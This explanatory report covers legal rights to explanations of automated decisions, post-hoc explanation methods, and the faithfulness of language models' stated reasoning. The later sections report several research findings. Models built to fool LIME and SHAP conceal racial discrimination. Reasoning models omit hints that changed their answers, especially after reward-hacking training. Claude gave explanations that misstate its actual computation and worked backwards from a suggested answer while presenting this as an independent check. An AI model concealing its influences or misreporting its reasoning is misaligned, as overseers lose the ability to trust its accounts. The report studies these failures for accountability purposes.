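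No court in these cases found that the system was impossible to explain. Northpointe and SAS knew their methods and chose not to reveal them. The Dutch government withheld its model to protect investigations. Idaho's software did arithmetic on a form, and the state could have told people which entries had lowered their budgets. These disputes are mainly evidence that vendors and agencies keep secrets, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that AI decisions can't be explained.

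As with classified military systems, secrecy and opacity need separate remedies. When a system is secret, a court can examine it in private, give an expert access under a confidentiality order or, as in Houston, tell the agency to stop using the score. An agency can avoid the problem by making disclosure to courts and affected people a condition of purchase. These remedies don't solve opacity if even the developers cannot say why a neural network refused someone a benefit.

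A court should therefore test an agency's claim that it cannot explain a result. It can let an independent expert run the system, change the inputs one at a time, and look at the training data and error rates. If the expert can say what would have changed the result, the agency could have said so too. If the expert cannot give a reliable account either, the agency has to show that other evidence supports its decision, or decide again without the score.

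Some officials would object that this deprives the public of more accurate tools. A legal duty to explain can push agencies to give up an opaque model that finds more fraud with fewer false accusations, and to use a cruder formula that treats more people wrongly. But someone whose own record contains a mistake needs to know what the agency relied on in order to correct it, however accurate the model is overall. The EU court's position on complexity puts the burden on the organisation that chose the system, which seems fair because the person affected had no say in the choice.

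### The rules in late 2026

Civil rules differ in which systems they cover and in how much they promise to the people affected.

| Rule | When it applies | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Decisions by companies and most public bodies that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied |
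| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
| US memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 | Federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
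| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and amended since | Federal systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them | Notice that the system is in use and a meaningful explanation of a refusal |

The GDPR's rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could try to avoid it by asking an official to approve every output. The EU court made this harder in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, another case about credit scoring. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. A separate EU directive covers policing and criminal justice.

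Article 86 of the AI Act avoids the difficulty because it covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI output. Annex III includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, evaluate students or assist judges. The right to an explanation is modest. An authority might satisfy it by explaining that software ranked the application, that an official considered the ranking, and that the main reason for refusal was two missing documents. It might not have to describe how the model arrived at the ranking, and many applicants would find that description less useful.

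The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for Annex III systems until as late as December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but relies on those rules' definition of a high-risk system, so if that definition were delayed, the right would apply to few decisions in the meantime.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor operates them. A person whom such a system nominates as a target therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86. If an army's software also helps a civilian authority decide asylum claims, the Act applies to that second use.

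American policy has moved away from individual explanation. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which gave agencies a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. The new memorandum has no general requirement to explain an output to the person affected, and it exempts national security systems. Someone refused without reasons may still have a good legal claim, but under older law rather than the AI policy. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, generally requires an agency to state its grounds briefly when it denies a written application, and due process may require more.

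Canada's directive comes closest to requiring agencies to give reasons for their decisions. It sorts systems into four impact levels and requires more explanation as the impact increases. Idaho's notices would have failed nearly all of the requirements at the higher levels, where the explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and how to interpret it, the justification for the decision, and the principal factors behind it.

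### When a chatbot writes the reasons

All these rules assume that the reasons already exist and that the difficulty is in obtaining them. But a language model can also produce reasons on request for a decision that somebody already wants to make. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) examined an example in its 7 May 2026 ruling on the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and cultural projects.

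In early 2025, staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, went through grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) looking for ones to cancel. NEH employees had already rated the grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants that the employees had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions in the agency's spreadsheet and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start with yes or no and then explain, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it.

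ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes. Its explanation summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI". It also answered yes for the recovery of ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they would shed light on Jewish thought. Fox put the answers into a spreadsheet under the heading "DEI Rationale" and sent it to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, without telling him that a chatbot had written them. McDonald replied that grants should continue if their rationale showed no DEI component, but that the decision was DOGE's. DOGE rejected his recommendation and sent the termination letters itself, with his name typed at the bottom.

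The recipients never saw the internal rationales, which were specific to each grant and often absurd. The letters they received gave coherent reasons that were the same for everyone. One version told them that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda.

When the recipients sued, the government produced 27 documents as its record of the decision. None showed who had selected the grants or by what criteria, and none mentioned ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon ordered a fuller search, which turned up about 3,700 more. She held that an agency must produce everything its decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly", because a court cannot otherwise tell whether the stated justification was the real one. She cited a 2019 Supreme Court decision that required "genuine justifications for important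 decisions" and rejected as contrived the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

McMahon found the terminations unlawful because they violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and because Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants. The use of AI was not itself the violation. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a note on the case by the law firm Feldesman, quotes McMahon as writing that the use of AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor gives the government a free hand. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, and the NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

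The ruling does not settle whether text from a chatbot can count as an agency's reasons. Authorship alone should not rule it out, since senior officials have long signed letters that their staff wrote. In Morgan v. United States (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence, but held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the person with the legal power to decide must consider the case. On that view, a generated text can become the agency's reasons if the authorised official has considered the evidence, actually relies on what the text says and is prepared to answer for it.

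The NEH rationales fall far short of this standard. McDonald, whose office had the legal power to make the decisions, did not know where the rationales came from and testified that some made no sense. Fox and his DOGE colleague made the decisions without authority and relied on short summaries.

The rationales also probably explained little. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. When nearly every grant is listed, a one-sentence rationale does little to explain why a particular grant was chosen. The prompt also required ChatGPT to give its verdict before its explanation, so the visible explanation could only defend an answer already given. The court suspected that ChatGPT had tailored its answers to what its users wanted. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and asking whether something relates "at all" to an undefined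 category would invite many yeses anyway.

Suppose a caseworker refuses a disability benefit on a hunch and then asks a language model to write the letter. The letter cites the correct regulation and accurate facts from the file, and an appeal tribunal finds nothing wrong with it. These reasons might justify the refusal, but they are not why the caseworker refused, so the applicant will be arguing against grounds that played no part in the decision. Only the sequence of events would reveal this, and a court that has just the finished letter must take the caseworker's word for it. If the agency also keeps the prompt, the draft, the caseworker's edits and the time of each, the court can see whether the caseworker had reasons before asking for the text.

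## How do after-the-fact explanation methods work, and when do they mislead?

A chatbot can write reasons for any decision, but the more established methods of explaining a model's output after the fact use calculations instead of generated text. They find which inputs affect the output most, either by running the model on altered inputs or by working through the network's equations. Researchers introduced the best-known methods between 2013 and 2017.

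LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, for example that the loan would have been approved if the applicant had earned 100 euros more.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that even a complicated model may behave simply close to a single case, in the way that a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. Suppose a benefits agency's model reads a written claim and gives it a fraud score of 0.9. To explain that score, LIME does the following:

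1. It splits the claim into parts that a person can recognise, in this case words.
2. It makes thousands of copies of the claim and deletes some randomly chosen words from each.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a formula that adds up one number for each word present, using perhaps ten words at most. The best formula is the one with the smallest total squared error, counting each copy according to its weight.

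The numbers in the formula are the explanation. If the number for the word "cash" is 0.3, deleting the word lowers the formula's result by 0.3. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

LIME only needs to run the model, so an outside expert could use it on a vendor's system without seeing the weights. It is also fairly fast for some models. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain an output from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining an output from an image network took about ten minutes.

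The result depends on several choices, including how to split up the input and how quickly the weights fall as copies become less similar. The copies are also random, so a second run can produce different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues described cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere. And if the model's output bends sharply even close to the original case, no simple formula will fit it. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user, because a reader cannot otherwise tell whether a LIME explanation is good.

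### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. Applied to a model, they divide its score among the input factors in the same way.

The calculation starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for having no information about the person. It might set every factor to zero, or use the average over past cases. The software then switches the factors one at a time from their baseline values to the person's real values and records how much the score changes at each step. A factor's effect can depend on which others the software has already switched, so it averages over every possible order. For factor i, this gives:

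φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that does not include i. |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the person's values and the rest have baseline values. The second bracket is the change in score from adding i to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

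*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this into a general method called SHAP. The paper proved that, among methods that explain a score by adding up one number per factor, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The numbers add up exactly to the difference between the score and the baseline score. A missing factor gets zero. If the model changes so that a factor contributes at least as much as before, whichever other factors are present, its number does not fall. The paper also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it weights its copies by a particular formula.

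This proof shows only how to divide a score consistently once someone has chosen a baseline. None of the three properties covers what would happen if one of the person's circumstances changed, which is often what an official or claimant wants to know. The proof still helps explain the method's appeal, because it seems to single out one correct answer.

### Two fraud scores with the same explanation

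Suppose a fraud model uses two yes-or-no factors: whether the claimant recently moved (a) and whether they share a bank account with another claimant (b). An agency might use either of two scoring rules. Score f is 0.9 when both factors are present and 0.1 otherwise. Score g is 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b.

| Factors present | Score f | Score g |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only a | 0.1 | 0.5 |
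| Only b | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A claimant with both factors scores 0.9 under either rule. With a baseline of zero for both factors, the Shapley value of a under f is the average of what a adds in the two possible orders. If a comes first, the score stays at 0.1, so a adds nothing. If a comes second, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so a adds 0.8. The average is 0.4, and by symmetry b also gets 0.4. Under g, each factor adds 0.4 in either order. The claimant therefore receives the same explanation under both rules, with 0.4 for the move and 0.4 for the shared account.

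Suppose the record of the move is a mistake and the agency deletes it. Score f falls to 0.1, while g falls only to 0.5. If the agency investigates everyone who scores above 0.45, the correction clears the claimant under f but not under g. Someone deciding whether to appeal would want to know which rule the agency uses, but couldn't tell from the explanation.

Both sets of Shapley values are correct, but removing the factor would lower the score by 0.4 only for g. It is easy to assume the same of f, because a chart that puts 0.4 next to "recently moved" seems to show how much the score would drop without that factor.

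A different baseline changes the Shapley values. Suppose the baseline is the average over all claimants, and half of them have each factor, independently of the other. The values are then 0.3 each under f and 0.2 each under g. These values distinguish the two rules, but f's values have changed even though the rule and the person are the same, and 0.3 is even further from the actual drop of 0.8.

LIME can fail in the same way. If it weights all four combinations of factors equally, it also assigns 0.4 to each factor under both rules. Checking the fit would reveal the problem, because LIME's formula matches g exactly but misses f by 0.2 on every combination. If LIME weights the combinations closest to the claimant's more heavily, the value it assigns to each factor under f rises towards 0.8.

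Neither factor in f has any effect alone, so dividing the credit between them is artificial. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. For f, a single score of 0.8 for "recently moved and shares an account" would be a much better explanation.

### Counterfactual explanations

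*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and get a different result in future. To find one, software runs the model on altered versions of the input and keeps the smallest change that produces a different decision. Like LIME, the method does not need access to the model's weights.

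Counterfactuals can distinguish f from g. Deleting the record of the move is enough to clear the claimant under f, but under g the agency would have to delete the records of both the move and the shared account. The EU court suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

Software that reports only one counterfactual may leave out other changes that would also have reversed the decision. Under f, for example, deleting the shared account would also have cleared the claimant. Someone also has to define the "smallest" change, for instance by deciding whether 100 euros of extra income is a bigger change than one more year at the same address. Two agencies with identical models could define it differently and give the same person different advice.

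The search also has to try combinations. Suppose a third rule flags anyone who has either factor. If a claimant has both, removing just one changes nothing, so an expert who varies the inputs one at a time might conclude that neither matters. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, a method that removed features one by one did badly on decision trees for this reason. With 20 yes-or-no factors there are about a million combinations. A computer may be able to try them all, but with hundreds of factors it can't, so the software must take shortcuts.

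### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to matter most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) described an early version based on the gradient, which measures how quickly the score for a label such as "launcher" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The map shows the pixels with the largest values as bright spots. Calculating the gradient requires access to the network's weights.

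A gradient describes only tiny changes. It shows what would happen if one pixel of camouflage netting became a shade lighter, which may be very different from what would happen if the netting were absent. Later methods tried to improve on it:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real one.
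- GradCAM uses one of the network's last layers instead of individual pixels, which gives a blurrier map.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives a sharper one.

Many of these maps look convincing because they often outline the object in the picture, as a person might if asked what they were looking at. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks, including Inception v3, which recognises everyday objects, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. A fully randomised network retains nothing it learned, so a faithful map of it should look very different from the trained network's map.

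The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map of one photograph, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised, even though the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the label no longer correlated with the original.

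In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so the networks could only memorise them. They trained the networks until they got more than 95% of the training examples right, but on new images the networks did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. They also showed that a simple edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

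Some explanation methods highlight nearly the same parts of an image whether the network is trained or has random weights. An analyst who sees a suspected launcher outlined by one of these methods could easily conclude, without good evidence, that the network looked at the right thing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the data and the task, so the 2018 results do not rule out those methods for every purpose. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from its maps for a random one. A military tester would therefore need to repeat such checks on the actual model, using images like those it will process. A method that passes may still be wrong about a particular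 image.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used after-the-fact explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had been given two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

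The researchers measured how common this is by training eight models on four datasets and comparing six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, had rated as high or low risk. For a neural network trained on those ratings, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders.

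The methods disagreed more on text. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, agreement varied widely between pairs of methods. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

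Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to data scientists and researchers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

The methods can disagree and still all be correct, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value compares the person with a baseline, so the two can rank the factors differently. But an official who wants to defend a decision could run all six methods and disclose only the most convenient result. It would be fairer to choose the method before seeing any results and to state what its numbers mean.

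*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more. That would make the explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the fraud example, Shapley values and equally weighted LIME agree perfectly about f, and both suggest the wrong drop.

### Models built to deceive

A dishonest supplier could also design a model so that its explanations look harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this with three kinds of data. They built models that decided purely by race, using data on criminal defendants and on crime rates, or purely by gender, using data on loan applicants. When they used one harmless factor to hide the role of race, LIME ranked that factor first for every defendant tested, and SHAP ranked it above race for 84% of defendants. SHAP was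 harder to fool with two such factors, but race still did not rank first in 67% of cases.

The models' decisions were still discriminatory. The model built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly racist rule, and the one built to fool SHAP matched it for 91% of defendants. Anyone who counted outcomes by race would have noticed. An agency buying a system should therefore not accept the vendor's LIME or SHAP charts as proof that it is fair, and should also examine the model's decisions on real cases.

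### What the impossibility theorems prove

The fraud example used two rules chosen to make a point, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such coincidences are always possible for flexible models. Its main theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. First, the numbers must add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. The paper calls this completeness, which is unrelated to a complete explanation in the sense of one that determines every output. Second, if the model adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature's number must depend only on that feature's contribution. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

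Suppose a loan model uses only income. An applicant scores 0.6, and the average score over the baseline population is 0.4. Income must account for the whole difference, so it gets +0.2. The model's score could rise or fall with income near the applicant's own, and the average would stay at 0.4 if the scores of people with very different incomes were adjusted to compensate. Income gets +0.2 either way, so the applicant cannot tell from that number whether a slightly higher income would raise the score.

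The theorem applies to any rule that decides, from the attribution alone, whether the score rises or falls. Such a rule has one guaranteed chance of being right for every model where the score rises, and another for every model where it falls. These two probabilities can add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves with 0.5 for each.

The proof requires that the feature can take more than a few values, that the baseline includes cases some distance from the person's own, and that the model is flexible enough to respond differently to a feature across its range. Ordinary neural networks are this flexible. Linear models are not, so the methods give the right answer for them. The theorem does not cover the yes-or-no factors in the fraud example, though they show a similar failure.

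The guarantee covers the worst possible model, which real training might rarely produce. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and explained the outputs for 20 examples. They then tried to tell from the explanations whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network again.

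SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the questions were about small changes. On images, every method was close to random guessing. These results are more worrying than the theorem because they came from ordinary networks that nobody had designed to make the methods fail. But the experiments tested only two questions, and the same numbers might be more useful for answering others.

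Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it enough times to find out. Their example involves ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether small changes to those pixels matter, with no false alarms. That is only four times as many runs as LIME needed for the example on a laptop. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits narrow questions such as "does the time stamp matter?" better than "what matters?"

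### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues used a less demanding test in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (first posted August 2025, revised November 2026). They asked whether an explanation tells someone who already knows the model's output anything more about how the model treats other cases.

Learning the person's score rules out some of the models the agency might be using, and the explanation may rule out more. To test whether the explanation is informative, we can draw random samples of other people and compare the patterns of scores the models could give them before and after the explanation. The explanation is informative if it eliminates some patterns for more than a negligible share of samples.

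The table gives the main results. A decision tree is a model that applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 20,000, and its depth is the largest number of tests it can apply to one case. An anchor explains a decision with a rule, such as "income below 20,000 and more than two defaults", and the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
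|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions in general, even if their slope is limited | Functions whose slope is limited and can change only gradually |
| Shapley values | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of unlimited depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of unlimited depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions that change at a limited rate, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
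| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest | None of the types studied | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

Most of these explanations are informative only if the recipient knows that the model is fairly simple. The exceptions guarantee something about a whole region of cases. For example, if a counterfactual is certain to be the closest one, every case closer to the person's own gets the same decision the person got. Search software usually cannot guarantee that a counterfactual is the closest, because it uses shortcuts.

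Collecting more explanations does not help. Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a flexible enough model can match them all and still behave in any way on the other cases.

These results set a strict standard, because the recipient must rule out models with certainty, including strange models that no normal training program would produce. Someone who used probabilities instead might learn a good deal from a hundred consistent explanations, a possibility Günther and colleagues leave to future research. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative even if it reveals something about only a tiny neighbourhood of cases, so passing the test does not make it useful. The paper covers only data in tables, so it does not directly apply to satellite images or language models.

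The conditions suggest that an agency could make an explanation more reliable by stating how far the score would clear the threshold and how much the score can change when an input changes. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that another 300 euros of monthly income would have been enough, with a score 0.02 above the threshold, and guarantees that a change of 100 euros never moves the score by more than 0.01. Then any income less than 200 euros above or below the suggested one would also succeed, if nothing else changes. Without the guarantee, an income one euro higher than the suggested one might fail.

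A model with limited depth can still be too large to read. A decision tree 20 questions deep, for example, can have about a million endpoints, more than anyone could follow. Explanations may therefore be informative about models too large to understand directly, though how informative they can be is still unknown.

### How developers use them

Even strong critics of these methods accept that they help developers find faults. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining opaque models to end users has failed, but acknowledges that the methods have largely helped developers with debugging. Günther and colleagues also say that explanations can be a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code.

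In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether internet posts came from a discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity. It was correct on about 94% of posts held back from training. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word came from the atheism group. When the researchers tried the model on websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%.

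Online workers with no machine-learning training then looked at LIME explanations and marked words that the model should ignore. After three rounds, which took each worker less than four minutes, the retrained models did much better on the websites. The workers had never seen those websites, so they could not have chosen words to suit them.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the model learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible basis for its decisions. After seeing which parts of the images LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.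 Some of this change may have come from looking at the same pictures a second time, and people could easily recognise the fault once they saw it. Still, a military tester checking whether a model relies on a time stamp in the corner of an image would be doing much the same thing.

These successes are compatible with the theorems, because a developer does not have to believe the explanation. If LIME highlights snow, the developer can put a husky on a snowy background and run the model again. If the explanation turns out to be wrong, the developer loses a few minutes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks.

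A person who has lost a benefit usually cannot run such a test. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a real challenge, because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP result disputes only an approximation of the model. This is a fair objection to attribution charts, but it is too broad for counterfactuals. If an agency tells a claimant that deleting the record of a recent move would have cleared them, an appeal tribunal can order the agency to rerun the model without that record.

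## Can a language model report the reasons behind its own answer?

Asking a language model to explain its answer seems easier than using LIME or Shapley values, because an official can get a fluent reply within seconds. Checking whether that reply is faithful to how the model produced the answer is difficult.

Suppose an analyst gives a language model a file of reports and asks whether a warehouse is an ammunition depot. The file includes a note from the analyst's superior, who thinks it is. The model answers yes. The analyst can look for the model's reasons in the text it wrote before answering, in an explanation requested afterwards, or in the calculations inside the network.

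The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. The software feeds each new fragment back into the network, so this text can affect the answer. In a long calculation it probably has to, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. On an easier question, the network may already be likely to give a particular answer before it writes any reasoning. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, in which the reasoning's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

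An explanation requested after a language model has answered cannot have affected the answer. The model produces it like any other text, by continuing the conversation. The explanation may draw on information left over from the earlier calculation, but ordinary training cannot check it against that calculation and mostly rewards text that people find convincing.

Researchers can look for evidence inside the network without relying on the model's own explanation, but they need access to the weights and still have to interpret what they find.

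### Planted hints

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. Researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it.

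There were six kinds of hint. In one, the user claimed that a professor favoured a certain answer. In another, the answer appeared in the question's metadata. Others used a visual pattern to mark the right answers to example questions, or included a statement that the answer came from unauthorised access to a computer system.

According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models mention hints slightly more often at first, then stopped helping. When training rewarded the models for exploiting such hints, they exploited them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

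Both models date from early 2025, and disclosure rates vary widely among newer ones. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did.

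Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Across the 12 models, it was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion or an authority's. The superior's note in the analyst's file is an influence of this kind. An agency therefore can't assume that a model's average disclosure rate applies to the influences most common in its own work.

These percentages are also less exact than they look, because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. A chain of thought might include the professor's opinion without any statement that it affected the answer. Young reports that three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance on hints that appealed to opinion.

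Many officials will see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases. Developers train final answers to be short and useful, which may lead models to leave out remarks about metadata. The models may therefore not be holding something back, even though the paper's title suggests that they are.

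A hint test can show that an account is unfaithful, but passing it doesn't show that the rest of the account is true. The model may mention the professor and still invent a reason for agreeing. Planted hints are also not much like the influences in a real file, which nobody has labelled in advance. Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, and an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people catch misbehaviour even if it is not strictly faithful. Both can be right, because monitoring for misbehaviour can work despite omissions that would be unacceptable in a statement of reasons.

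### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared a model's explanation with what researchers could see inside the network. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how it got there, described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

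The researchers found something different inside the network, where two calculations ran side by side:

1. One worked with rough sizes. It combined "about 36" with "about 60" and produced a sum somewhere near 92.
2. The other worked with last digits. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produced "ends in 5".

The model needs both the rough sum and the last digit to find the answer. For example, if the rough calculation places the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. The researchers saw no step that carried a 1.

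The part of the network that combined a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in text with no plus sign. In one case, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal, and the right year was 36 years after 1959. This suggests that the network had learned a general component for such sums rather than just memorising this one.

The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1, so it learned to explain addition that way. It also had to predict correct sums, and training could adjust its weights in any way that produced them.

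The schoolbook explanation is a false account of what the network did, but it is still a good demonstration that 36 plus 59 is 95, because anyone can check each step. A stated reason can therefore support an answer without having caused it.

The same research included a case in which a model's chain of thought gave a false account of how it reached its answer. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, which it could not calculate internally. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research, reports that the model's text described using a calculator when the network had guessed. The researchers then gave it the same problem with a suggested answer, 4, and asked it to check. The text set out a calculation that arrived at 4, but the network had worked backward from the suggested answer to find an intermediate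 value that would give 4 when multiplied by five. On an easier problem, the written steps matched the internal ones.

An analyst who asks a model to "double-check" a conclusion is making much the same request. If the conclusion is in the prompt, the model can work backwards from it, and the result will read like an independent check. It is safer to leave the conclusion out of the prompt and compare it with the model's answer afterwards.

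### How tracing works and how much it covers

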